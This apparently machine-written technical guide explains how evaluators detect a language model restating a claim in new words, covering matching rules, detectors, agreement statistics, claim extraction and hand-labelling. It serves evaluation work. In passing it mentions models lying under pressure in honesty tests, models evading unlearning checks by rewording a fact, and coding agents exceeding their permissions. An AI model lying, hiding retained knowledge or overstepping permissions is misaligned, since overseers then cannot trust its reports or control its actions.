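# Detecting when an AI model repeats a claim in different words

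## What it means to detect a repeated claim

Detecting a repeated claim means deciding whether a later statement asserts the same thing as an earlier one, regardless of wording. Many safety tests of large language models require this because they count how often a model asserts a particular claim, such as one it denies elsewhere or a fact its developers tried to remove from it. Counting only exact repetitions would miss every rewording, while a loose search for similar sentences would include statements that assert something else.

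All these tests follow much the same procedure. An evaluator chooses a *target claim*, the claim to be checked for repetition, and collects a set of outputs from the model. Each output is paired with the target and judged "same claim" or "different claim" under a *matching rule*, a written definition of when two statements count as the same claim. An output that asserts the target claim in any wording is a *recurrence*, and the recurrence rate is the share of outputs judged "same claim". If 30 of 200 outputs are judged "same claim", the rate is 15%. People can label a few hundred pairs by hand, but for larger sets evaluators use a *detector*, any automatic method that gives the verdict.

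The task is older than chatbots. The Text Analysis Conference's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) gave each competing system a statement, such as "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner", and up to 100 sentences that a search engine pulled from news articles. The system had to return every sentence from which the statement followed, and some statements had no such sentence. One correct sentence quotes the headline "Armstrong's Lie" and then mentions "the Texan" and his "first Tour win". It counts because the context shows that these words refer to Lance Armstrong and the Tour de France.

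### Why safety evaluations need it

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) evaluates honesty by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with what it asserts in reply to a neutral question, and counts a lie when the two differ. One assertion may be in the middle of a press statement and the other in a one-line answer, so an evaluator has to decide whether they make the same claim before counting a lie.

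A consistency evaluation looks for answers that conflict with earlier ones. For example, *PICon* (2026), a test of AI agents that play a persona, marks a conflict when an agent gives its age as 30 and later as 40. *RankJudge* (2026) creates conflicts that are much harder to see, for instance by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors" and rewording the rest.

Unlearning methods try to remove chosen material, the *forget set*, from a trained model. An evaluator then questions the model about that material and compares its replies with stored *reference answers*. Many evaluations, including the one in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), make this comparison with ROUGE-L, which counts shared words. Singh, Müller and colleagues criticize ROUGE-L in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) because it ignores synonyms and paraphrases, so a model can restate a fact in new words and pass as having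 forgotten it.

### A running example

Suppose the target claim is "The Arden Bridge closed in 2019 because of corrosion." The bridge is invented. A model has produced six candidates:

- (A) "Corrosion forced the Arden Bridge to shut in 2019."
- (B) "The Arden Bridge closed in 2019."
- (C) "The Arden Bridge closed in 2018 because of corrosion."
- (D) "The Arden Bridge did not close in 2019 because of corrosion."
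- (E) "Some engineers say corrosion closed the Arden Bridge in 2019."
- (F) "Rust", in reply to the question "Why did the Arden Bridge close in 2019?"

Most readers would immediately accept A as a repeat of the target. B follows from the target but leaves out the cause, so a speaker who asserts B has not asserted the target. C changes one digit. D denies the target without specifying what is wrong with it, since the bridge may have stayed open, closed in another year, or closed for another reason. E attributes the claim to some engineers, and the speaker may or may not agree with them. Ren and colleagues class wording like "some people say" as non-committal. F asserts nothing on its own, but read together with the question, it asserts nearly all of the target.

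Wording is a poor guide here. C and D each keep eight of the target's nine words, A keeps six, and F keeps none, yet F repeats the target's claim and C and D do not. A pair whose wording and meaning suggest different verdicts is a *hard pair*, so the target forms a hard pair with each of C, D and F.

### The kinds of detector

The simplest detectors directly compare the text of two statements. A word-overlap score counts the words they share. An embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how close the two lists are. A paraphrase classifier is a model trained on labelled pairs to predict whether one statement paraphrases the other.

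A *paraphrase* expresses the same content as another statement in different words. Logicians require exactly the same meaning, while linguists accept roughly the same meaning. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) uses the linguists' definition. Its list of 25 ways to make a paraphrase is broad enough to match "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube", which would be a bad match for someone counting lies. A detector built on paraphrase data therefore reflects what the people who labelled the data counted as a paraphrase.

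One text *entails* another if a person who reads the first would typically conclude that the second is most likely true. Under the Text Analysis Conference guidelines, the reader may also draw on background knowledge, but that knowledge must not be enough without the text. Entailment has a direction, and here it holds only from the target to B.

An *NLI model* (for natural language inference) labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Neutral means that the first text neither supports the second nor rules it out. The correct label is neutral when B is the first text and the target is the second, and contradiction when D replaces B. Such models need many labelled examples, and *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) supplied about 570,000 sentence pairs.

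An *LLM judge* is a large language model that receives the pair, or an answer together with its question, and a prompt requesting a verdict. *FactCorrector* (2026) prompts its judge to decide whether a candidate is "semantically equivalent" to a reference statement, and includes worked examples. In one of them, "She bought a car yesterday" does not match "She bought a red car yesterday" because the color is missing. B fails by the same standard. LLM judges can come close to human verdicts. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) used one to decide whether two claims from peer reviews were equivalent, and its verdicts matched a human check 89.3% of the time. Whether 89.3% is a good result depends on how many of the pairs were true matches.

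### Right and wrong verdicts

A detector can correctly flag a repeated claim, miss one, correctly pass a new claim, or wrongly flag one as a repeat. The table shows these four outcomes by comparing the detector's verdict with the correct one, which is the verdict the matching rule requires. In practice, the correct verdicts come from human labellers, and disagreement among them limits how well anyone can show a detector to perform.

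| | Detector: "same claim" | Detector: "different claim" |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth: same claim** | true match | missed match |
| **Truth: different claim** | false match | true non-match |

Three ratios summarize the table:

- *Sensitivity* (also *recall*) is the share of truly matching pairs that the detector finds: true matches ÷ (true matches + missed matches).
- *Specificity* is the share of truly different pairs that it rejects: true non-matches ÷ (true non-matches + false matches).
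- *Precision* is the share of its "same" verdicts that are correct: true matches ÷ (true matches + false matches).

Suppose a strict matching rule accepts only A, and a detector accepts any candidate containing at least six of the target's nine words. A and B contain six, E contains seven, and C and D contain eight, so the detector accepts all five and rejects only F. Its sensitivity is 100% because it finds the one true match. Its specificity is 20% because it rejects one of the five non-matches, and its precision is 20% because one of the five candidates it accepts is a true match. The measured recurrence rate is five in six, when the true rate is one in six.

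A detector's sensitivity tends to fall as its specificity rises, and changing two words in a prompt can be enough to cause this. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on some sets of sentence pairs that were all paraphrases and others that contained none. When asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", the model accepted 88% of the true pairs and rejected 91% of the false ones, averaged over the sets. When asked whether they were "semantically equivalent", it rejected 99% of the false pairs but accepted only 59% of the true ones. Larger current models may well do better on both measures, but the tradeoff is general.

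Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of pairs that truly match. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 500 of 1,000 pairs truly match, it finds 450 of them and adds 50 false matches, so its precision is 90%. If only 50 truly match, it finds 45 and adds 95 false matches. Its precision drops to 32%, and it reports a recurrence rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%. An evaluator who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can correct for much of this error, but knowing only that it is "90% accurate" is not enough, because that figure does not separate missed matches from false ones.

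### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label the same pairs will agree on some of them by luck, and so will a person and a detector. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts that luck. Write *p*ₒ for the share of pairs on which the two raters agree and *p*ₑ for the share on which they would agree if each kept to their own overall rate of "same" verdicts but handed the verdicts out at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

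A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less. For two labels, *p*ₑ is the product of the raters' rates of "same" plus the product of their rates of "different".

In each column below, the raters label 200 pairs and agree on 85% of them. Each rater calls 50% of the pairs "same" in the first column and 10% in the second.

| | Each calls 50% "same" | Each calls 10% "same" |
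|---|---|---|
| Both say "same" | 85 | 5 |
| Both say "different" | 85 | 165 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement *p*ₑ | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17 |

In the second column, each rater marked 20 pairs as "same", but they agreed on only five of those, so they barely agree about what a repeated claim looks like. The 85% comes almost entirely from pairs that both easily dismissed, which are common when an evaluation contains few repeated claims. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give a clearer example with 100 items, ten of them positive. A judge that finds five of the ten and makes no other errors has 95% accuracy and a kappa of 0.64, while a judge that always answers "no" still has 90% accuracy but a kappa of zero.

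Published results show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had two team members check whether people had kept the same label and the same reason across two versions of a task. They agreed on 89.1% of the 101 cases that both checked, with a kappa of 0.74. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used two automatic classifiers to assess whether a model's written reasoning was faithful. They agreed on 82.3% of one type of case, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% of another, with a kappa of 0.42, so the type with higher raw agreement had the lower kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 LLM judges with reference labels on MT-Bench, a test set of chatbot answers, and found raw agreement at least 33 percentage points above kappa for every judge. A judge with 85% agreement there has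 a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but that cannot be right, because balanced labels hold chance agreement to 50% or less, and 85% agreement with a kappa of 0.48 implies chance agreement of about 71%.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is very rare, because *p*ₑ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks, and a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their permissions, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between an LLM judge and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, although the judge and annotators agreed in most cases. The same judge reached 0.85 on another kind. Because skewed labels are common in safety work, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

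*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and rejects kappa for choosing a judge. It argues that kappa measures consistency between two raters, whereas the person choosing a judge wants correctness against a known truth, where correcting for chance has no purpose. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity supports this. Its kappa is 0.80 when half the pairs match and 0.43 when 5% do, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 90% both times. The argument is sound when the truth is known. Two people labelling pairs for the first time have no settled truth to compare their labels against, so kappa is still a reasonable measure if the base rate is reported with it.

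Neither kappa nor accuracy shows whether a detector is strict or lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that both measures stay the same if the numbers of false matches and missed matches are swapped. This is a serious problem for a recurrence rate, because false matches raise the rate and missed matches lower it. They recommend publishing all four counts, from which readers can calculate every other figure.

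## Writing the rule for when two statements make the same claim

The matching rule determines which verdicts are correct, but researchers have no standard rule to copy. According to *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), they have not agreed on a definition of paraphrase, and general-purpose collections vary substantially in the kinds of paraphrase they contain. An evaluator therefore has to write a rule that fits the purpose of the test, preferably before looking at any outputs, because a rule written afterwards can be biased toward the result the evaluator expects.

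### Four candidate rules

Most rules in use are versions of these four:

- *Mutual entailment*: the output entails the target, and the target entails the output.
- *One-way entailment*: entailment in one chosen direction is enough. Usually the output has to entail the target.
- *Same answer*: the evaluator fixes a question in advance, and two statements match if they give the same answer to it.
- *Same fact-check*: two statements match if a single fact-check would settle both.

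The table applies the rules to the six candidates. F is judged together with its question, rust counts as corrosion, and the same-answer rule uses the question "Did the Arden Bridge close in 2019 because of corrosion?"

| Candidate | Mutual entailment | Output entails target | Same answer | Same fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | match | match | match | match |
| B (no cause) | no | no | no | match |
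| C (2018) | no | no | no | match |
| D (denial) | no | no | no | match |
| E ("some engineers say") | no | no | no | in part |
| F ("Rust") | match | match | match | match |

Mutual entailment suits an evaluator who has no target claim and wants to group outputs by meaning, but it is too strict for counting how often a model repeats a claim. "The Arden Bridge closed in March 2019 because corrosion had weakened two cables" asserts the target, but it fails the test because the target does not entail the month or the cables. One-way entailment from output to target accepts it, so this is the natural rule for counting.

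The rule has to state the direction of entailment. If the target only needs to entail the output, B matches and the sentence about the cables does not. This reversed rule may be useful as an extra check in an unlearning evaluation, since a model that still gives the year of the closure has kept part of the fact. But it also accepts nearly empty statements, such as "The Arden Bridge was open at some point."

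The same-answer rule works well when the evaluator can write the question first, and it works for short replies like F too. Ren and colleagues use a version of it to measure honesty. The question determines which parts of the claim count. If the question is "Why did the Arden Bridge close?", C gives the same answer as the target, because the year doesn't matter. If the question is "When did the Arden Bridge close?", B gives the same answer as the target and C does not.

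The same-fact-check rule comes from journalism, where it saves people from checking one claim twice. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching*, define claim matching this way and accept that "the sky is blue" therefore matches "the sky is red". One report on when and why the Arden Bridge closed would settle A, B, C, D and F, but only part of E, because it would not establish whether any engineers had said so. An honesty evaluation cannot use this rule to count how often a claim recurs, because the rule treats a lie and its correction as the same claim. The rule is useful at the start of a consistency evaluation, though, because it groups answers on the same matter even when they contradict each other, and the evaluator can then separate agreement from conflict.

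*Semantic similarity models for automated fact-checking* (Larraz, Míguez and Sallicati, 2023) compares several definitions that fact-checkers use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, requires a shared truth condition, meaning that one statement cannot be true while the other is false. That excludes C and D. Yet the paper's example of this definition, "It is raining in London" and "It is damp outside", doesn't meet it, because streets stay damp after rain stops. A looser definition, by Jiang and colleagues, also groups messages that give similar information about a different person or event, so a claim about corrosion closing some other bridge might match.

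Larraz and colleagues built a tool, ClaimCheck, that finds repeated falsehoods in political speech. In their labelled examples, a claim of more than 4,100 arrests and a claim of nearly 9,000 count as similar, because both give the number of arrests for gender-based violence during the same emergency. This rule suits a tool that points a journalist to an earlier fact-check, since the journalist will see both figures. An unlearning evaluator who used the same rule would count the model as remembering a number it got wrong.

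### What the rule has to settle

Each of the four rules leaves many pairs undecided, and "count paraphrases as the same claim" is a poor way to decide them. The broad definition used by Bhagat and Hovy accepts "their buses might accommodate 40 students" as a paraphrase of "their buses seat 40 students", but only the second sentence commits the speaker to the buses holding 40 students.

Bhagat and Hovy also tested how often people accept each class of change as a paraphrase. They applied each class to sentences from a large text collection, and two annotators judged the results. The table shows six of the 25 classes, with the share of judgments that accepted each.

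| Change | Example pair | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number | "32 miles from here" / "around 30 minutes from here" | 95% |
| Outside knowledge | "The government declared victory" / "Bush declared victory" | 95% |
| General or specific word | "this weekend" / "this Saturday" | 80% |
| Modality | "Google must buy YouTube" / "Google bought YouTube" | 80% |
| Tense | "Pat loved Chris" / "Pat loves Chris" | 70% |
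| Antonym with negation | "Pat ate" / "Pat did not starve" | 65% |

Each figure rests on only ten sentence pairs, so one judgment moves it by five points. The pairs that needed outside knowledge came from existing paraphrase collections, so a high rate is unsurprising there. Even so, the results are a warning that C could easily pass as a paraphrase of the target. Someone who accepts "about 25 soldiers" for "at least 23 soldiers", another of the paper's examples, has little reason to reject 2018 for 2019.

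A hedge such as "probably" or "possibly" weakens a claim without removing it. The rule can ignore hedges, treat every hedged statement as not asserting the claim, or set a cutoff between strong and weak hedges. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but if the rule doesn't specify one, each labeller will choose their own.

The verb in an attribution strongly affects whether the speaker is committed to the claim. "Inspectors discovered that corrosion closed the bridge" commits the speaker to the cause, while "some engineers say" does not. Ren and colleagues likewise accept "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite answer. Attribution matters much less for unlearning, because a model that produces E has still disclosed the year and the cause.

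A model can also repeat every word of a claim while rejecting it, as in "It is a myth that the Arden Bridge closed in 2019 because of corrosion." The rule should therefore be based on what the output as a whole asserts. It also has to specify how to treat quotations and text that the model writes on someone else's behalf, such as a press statement.

Level of detail is harder, because the same omission can be harmless in one sentence and important in another. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the pair "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick". In many settings these are nearly equivalent, because "my" picks out the same animal. But someone who dislikes chihuahuas may like other dogs, so replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" there would change the claim. One practical solution is to list the parts of the target that a matching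 output must contain. For the bridge, these are its name, the closure, the year and the cause.

The rule should state how much numbers and dates can differ. Larraz and colleagues point out that politicians round their figures or switch from absolute numbers to relative ones, so a rule that requires identical digits will miss real repeats. A reasonable rule might accept rounding but reject a different value. It could require years to match exactly, and treat "in the late 2010s" as missing detail rather than as a conflict. Tense can also show when something happens. Wahle notes that "I went to the party" and "I'll go to the party" are typically not paraphrases, although "I am going" and "I go" often are.

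Finally, the rule has to specify how much context the labeller may use. F has to be read with its question, and pronouns or words like "yesterday" depend on the surrounding text. The speaker can matter too. Larraz and colleagues observe that a regional politician is probably talking about the region, while a national politician who says the same sentence means the whole country.

Put together, a rule for an honesty evaluation of the bridge claim could read:

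> Mark "same claim" if the output, read with the question it answers, commits the speaker to the claim that the Arden Bridge closed in 2019 because of corrosion. Ignore added detail. Accept "rust" for corrosion and "probably" as a commitment. Mark "different claim" if the year or the cause is missing or different, if the output only reports or quotes what others say, or if it says only that the claim may be true.

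A and F match under this rule, so the recurrence rate is two in six. An unlearning evaluator who wants to catch any disclosure might also count partial and attributed statements as matches. B and E would then match as well, and the rate would double to four in six.

### Rules inside published judge prompts

Evaluators who use an LLM judge often don't write a separate rule, so the judge's prompt serves as the rule. Published prompts differ on the points above.

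In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) audit models that interpret images, looking for a model whose answers are unusually uniform and unlike those of other models. To group the answers, they ask a judge whether one response entails another, then ask the reverse. They instruct the judge to compare core claims and ignore differences in "wording or detail level".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how confident a model's answers sound and uses two rules for matching statements. The grouping prompt requires entailment in both directions but tells the judge to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" is grouped with the same statement without "I guess". The grading prompt is one-way, and an answer passes if it "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer.

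Ren and colleagues take the opposite approach and treat uncommitted wording as giving no clear answer. The table shows how A to F would score on a literal reading of each set of instructions, where the target is either the other response or the correct answer. A real judge may score them differently.

| Candidate | Liao and colleagues | Yeh and colleagues, grouping | Yeh and colleagues, grading | Ren and colleagues |
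|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same | same | same | same |
| B | same, if the cause is a detail | different | different | no clear answer |
| C | unclear | different | different | different |
| D | different | different | different | different |
| E | unclear | probably same | probably same | no clear answer |
| F | probably different | same | same | same, if the judge sees the question |

The instructions from Liao and colleagues leave the most to the judge. B does not logically entail the target, but it may cover the "core claim" if the judge takes the cause to be a detail. The FactCorrector prompt, by contrast, counts a missing detail as a difference. F fails because the template has places for the two responses but none for the question. This omission probably matters little for the longer answers in *VISTA*, but it would matter a great deal in a test with one-word replies.

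Ignoring detail can also put incompatible claims in the same group. If B matches the target, it also matches "The Arden Bridge closed in 2019 because a ship hit it." *VISTA* groups any two responses connected by a chain of matches, so B could link responses that give incompatible causes. Liao and colleagues tried a stricter grouping rule and found little change, with 138 suspicious cases instead of 142. However, their audit mainly examines a model's overall stance toward a subject, and a count of specific facts would be more vulnerable to errors from such chains.

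Yeh and colleagues' instruction to ignore hedges is right for their study, because they measure confidence separately and do not want it to affect the groups. In an honesty evaluation, the same instruction would turn a guess into an assertion, and might do the same to a claim introduced by "some engineers say". Anyone who borrows a prompt should therefore check what its original users were measuring.

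Small changes in wording can also replace one rule with another. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tried several prompts, including "Do A and B express the same meaning?", "Do A and B both refer to the same event?" and one asking whether B is "guaranteed true" given A. C should fail the question about meaning but arguably passes the one about events, because C and the target describe the same closure and disagree about its date. The "guaranteed" version tests one-way entailment, so the verdict on B depends on which statement the evaluator puts first.

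### Splitting a long output into single claims

The target is one sentence, but a model's output may run to several paragraphs. Evaluators often split such an output into single claims and compare each one with the target. The split can itself create or hide a match. Suppose a model writes:

> The Arden Bridge closed in 2019. The cause was corrosion, not the flood that one newspaper had blamed.

| Careful split | Bad split |
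|---|---|
| The Arden Bridge closed in 2019 because of corrosion. | The Arden Bridge closed in 2019. |
| A flood did not close the Arden Bridge. | The cause was corrosion. |
| One newspaper blamed a flood for the closure of the Arden Bridge. | A flood closed the Arden Bridge. |

Only the careful split contains the target. In the bad split, one fragment lacks the cause and another does not identify the bridge. The bad split also adds an assertion, absent from the output, that a flood closed the bridge. An evaluator using it to count how often the model spreads the flood story would count an output that corrects the story as a repetition of it.

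Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, try to prevent such errors with Claimify, a method that uses an LLM in three stages. It first discards content that nobody could verify, such as opinions. It then uses context to resolve ambiguous wording, or drops the sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning. Finally, it rewrites what remains as self-contained claims, with inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets help with matching because they show a labeller which words Claimify added.

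Claimify is built for fact-checking, so some of its choices need adjusting when the goal is to count how often a claim recurs. Its first stage removes the target claim if that claim is an opinion. Its second stage dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the LLM, and any recurrence in those sentences goes uncounted.

There is no general principle for when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim about each state, but that one could continue down to "California exists". In a recurrence test, a natural place to stop is the target claim's own level of detail. The bridge claim combines a closure, a year and a cause, so the split should keep those three together wherever the output does.

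The last step is to remove duplicate claims within each answer. If an answer gives the cause of the closure at the start and again at the end, a count of claims records two recurrences, while a count of outputs records one. Removing duplicates requires its own matching rule, and missing context should be restored first. An answer about two bridges may say "It closed in 2019" once about each, and deleting either sentence would lose a claim.

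### How well extraction works

Metropolitansky and Larson measure whether the source entails the extracted claims, as well as coverage and decontextualization. *Coverage* means that the claims capture the source's verifiable content and leave out the rest. For example, a good method extracts the numbers of stars and stripes from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", whereas the claim "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" omits both numbers.

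*Decontextualization* means that a claim keeps the context it needs. To test this, an LLM writes a second version of the claim with all the available context, a search gathers evidence for each version, and a fact-checking prompt determines whether the evidence supports each version. The claim fails if adding the context changes the verdict. For example, if John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast on electric vehicles, the bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could fail a fact-check because he opposes them in other fields. A claim also fails if both versions pass on different grounds, as when evidence about a building architect named Miller appears to confirm a claim about the architect of an immigration policy.

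The team compared Claimify with three other LLM-based methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for both extraction and evaluation. The context column uses evidence from Google Search.

| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable details captured | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
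| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

In recurrence counts, claims that do not follow from the source can create false matches, and missed details hide true ones. DnD captures the most detail, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the source. VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the source, but it misses 44% of the verifiable details, which could substantially lower a recurrence rate. With every method, roughly a fifth of claims fail the context test. A simple version of this test for matching is to restore the missing context and check whether the verdict on the pair changes.

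Claimify's inventors also designed this evaluation, so a separate comparison is useful. In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted five extraction methods to produce English claims from sentences in four languages, all with GPT-5.1, and compared the results with claims that human annotators had approved. They scored each method with F1, which combines precision and recall. When only exact matches counted, Claimify averaged 71 out of 100, VeriScore 49 and DnDScore 17. When partial matches also counted, the scores were 74, 68 and 44. Claimify leads under both rules, but its lead over VeriScore is much smaller under the looser one. The comparison may favor Claimify somewhat, because the annotators edited machine-written drafts and Song, Chen and colleagues had used an adapted Claimify to select the sentences.

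### Aligning two sets of claims

Some evaluations have no single target and instead compare two long outputs, such as two accounts of the same event. After splitting both outputs into claims, the evaluator has to decide which claims in one match which claims in the other.

In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) pair the claims in two sets one to one. They score the similarity of every possible pair, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total score. If one set is larger, its unpaired claims score zero.

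This penalizes missing and extra claims, but it also penalizes splitting a claim into smaller ones. Suppose one set contains the bridge target and the other contains "The Arden Bridge closed in 2019" and "Corrosion closed the Arden Bridge". Together the two claims convey nearly everything in the target, but only one of them can be matched to it.

The number of claims each model extracts can change which model ranks best. Makaiová and colleagues had models extract claims from 60 Czech news comments, and an LLM judge scored how similar the results were to human-written claims. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 45 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lowest, at 41. When the models were told how many claims to extract, Sonnet rose to 67 and came first, while GPT-4o mini reached only 51 and came last. GPT-4o mini had originally ranked first largely because it wrote fewer surplus claims. Two human annotators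 also disagreed on the number of claims, differing by about two per comment in a second set of comments that averaged about three claims each.

Song and colleagues let one claim match several others, but give it only partial credit when it does. They also replace the yes-or-no verdict with six labels: exact match, first claim more specific, second claim more specific, each adds something, contradiction, and unrelated. In the bridge example, A is an exact match, B is less specific than the target, and C and D are contradictions. E has no obvious label because none of them covers attribution.

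Finer labels let an evaluator record the relation first and decide later which relations count as a repeat, but they can be harder to apply. ClaimCheck began with a third label, "related", and dropped it after its annotators kept disagreeing. Song and colleagues report that a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 93% average accuracy over the six labels. However, they built most of their test pairs by rewriting exact matches, and naturally occurring pairs are likely to be less clear-cut.

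They then used that model to compare 300 English Wikipedia biographies with longer versions in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. The English article fully covered 13.9% of the claims in the other version. Another 26.2% matched an English claim but added detail, and 11.4% conflicted with one. A rule that requires full coverage would count 14% of the claims as repeats. A rule that ignores differences in detail would count 40%, and the same-fact-check rule, which also accepts conflicting claims, would count about 52%.

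## Labelling pairs by hand and measuring how far people agree

Even when a matching rule is carefully written, people need to apply it to real pairs. Their labels show whether different readers understand the rule the same way, and the evaluator can measure a detector against those labels.

### Choosing the pairs

Most of the set should be a random sample of the outputs that the evaluation will count, each paired with the target claim. A random sample has roughly the same base rate as the full collection, so precision measured on the sample also applies to the collection. However, the sample will contain very few rare cases. If 5% of outputs repeat the target, 200 random pairs will contain about ten true matches and possibly no denials.

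An evaluator therefore also searches the outputs for hard pairs and writes more where the search finds too few. The table gives examples for the bridge claim, with verdicts under the honesty rule from the previous section.

| Type | Same claim | Different claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The Arden Bridge, which closed in 2019, would not have closed without corrosion." | "It was not corrosion that closed the Arden Bridge in 2019." |
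| Number or name | "Corrosion closed the 60-year-old Arden Bridge in 2019." | "Corrosion closed the Alden Bridge in 2019." |
| Hedge | "The Arden Bridge probably closed in 2019 because of corrosion." | "The Arden Bridge may have closed in 2019 because of corrosion." |
| Attribution | "Inspectors discovered that corrosion had closed the Arden Bridge in 2019." | "A newspaper reported that corrosion closed the Arden Bridge in 2019." |
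| Detail | "Corrosion in two cables closed the Arden Bridge in March 2019." | "Corrosion closed the Arden Bridge." |
| Length | A page of local history that gives the year in one paragraph and corrosion as the cause in another | The same page with a flood as the cause |
| Language | "Die Arden-Brücke wurde 2019 wegen Korrosion geschlossen." | The same German sentence with "Hochwasser" (flooding) as the cause |

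Each type needs some pairs labelled "same" and some labelled "different". If every pair containing "not" is labelled "different", a detector that only looks for "not" will get them all right. Large collections can have this problem too. *PAWS* (2019) contains 108,463 pairs that share many words, including pairs with the words rearranged, as in "The bridge closed after the tunnel opened" and "The tunnel closed after the bridge opened". In one group of its generated pairs, 94.9% were paraphrases, so a detector could score well there by always answering "same". About 12% of the generated examples also failed a first check by human readers, which is a good reason to read machine-written pairs before anyone labels them.

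Using a detector to pick the pairs causes a different problem, because people never see the pairs it overlooks. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, built the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) of 5,801 sentence pairs by having a classifier select likely paraphrases from a larger collection. This finds paraphrases efficiently, but an evaluator who did the same would overestimate a detector's sensitivity, because the test would leave out the rewordings that are hardest to detect.

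Results for the random sample and the hard pairs should stay separate. Adding 100 hard pairs, half of them matches, to 200 random pairs with ten matches would raise the base rate from 5% to 20%, and any precision figure for the combined set would be too high.

### Collecting the labels

At least three people should label every pair, without seeing each other's labels or the detector's output. Three labels are usually enough for an easy pair. If 90% of all possible labellers would say "same", a majority of three will say so 97% of the time. But if only 60% would say "same", a majority of three will say so 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. When labellers are divided, extra labels are mainly useful for measuring how divided they are.

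For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) had to exclude careless workers without also excluding people who honestly disagreed. They first found pairs that more than 95% of 50 people labelled the same way. New workers had to label five easy pairs correctly, then get at least 75% of a practice set right. After that, about one pair in ten was a hidden check, and workers who scored below 75% on the checks lost access. This screening works well because it tests attention only on pairs with a clear answer.

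The evaluator should store every label with an anonymous code for the labeller. MRPC has only one yes-or-no label per pair, so a user cannot tell which pairs the labellers disagreed on. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, call for releasing individual labels in datasets of human preferences, mainly to preserve differences in people's values. Individual labels have a more practical use in claim matching, where they are needed to calculate the best performance a detector could achieve.

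It also helps to have each person label some pairs again weeks later. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into item difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing conditions such as tiredness. Only repeated labels from the same person can cleanly separate the last two.

### How far people agree

People agree fairly well on whether two sentences are paraphrases, even when the sentences share most of their words. In *PAWS*, individual labels matched the majority of five labels 92.0% of the time for pairs from the question site Quora and 94.7% for pairs from Wikipedia. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each person's label also counts toward the majority. Each label took only about 24 seconds, but the pairs were single sentences, and long model outputs will probably be harder to label.

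Annotators can rank systems consistently even when they agree only moderately with each other. In *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde (2025) repeated an earlier study in which people judged how well four paraphrase systems preserved meaning. The annotators agreed only moderately, but the four systems ranked in the same order as before. A stable ranking does not show that a recurrence rate is accurate, however, because the rate is an absolute figure.

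People agree less about inference. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people per pair how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Raters answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

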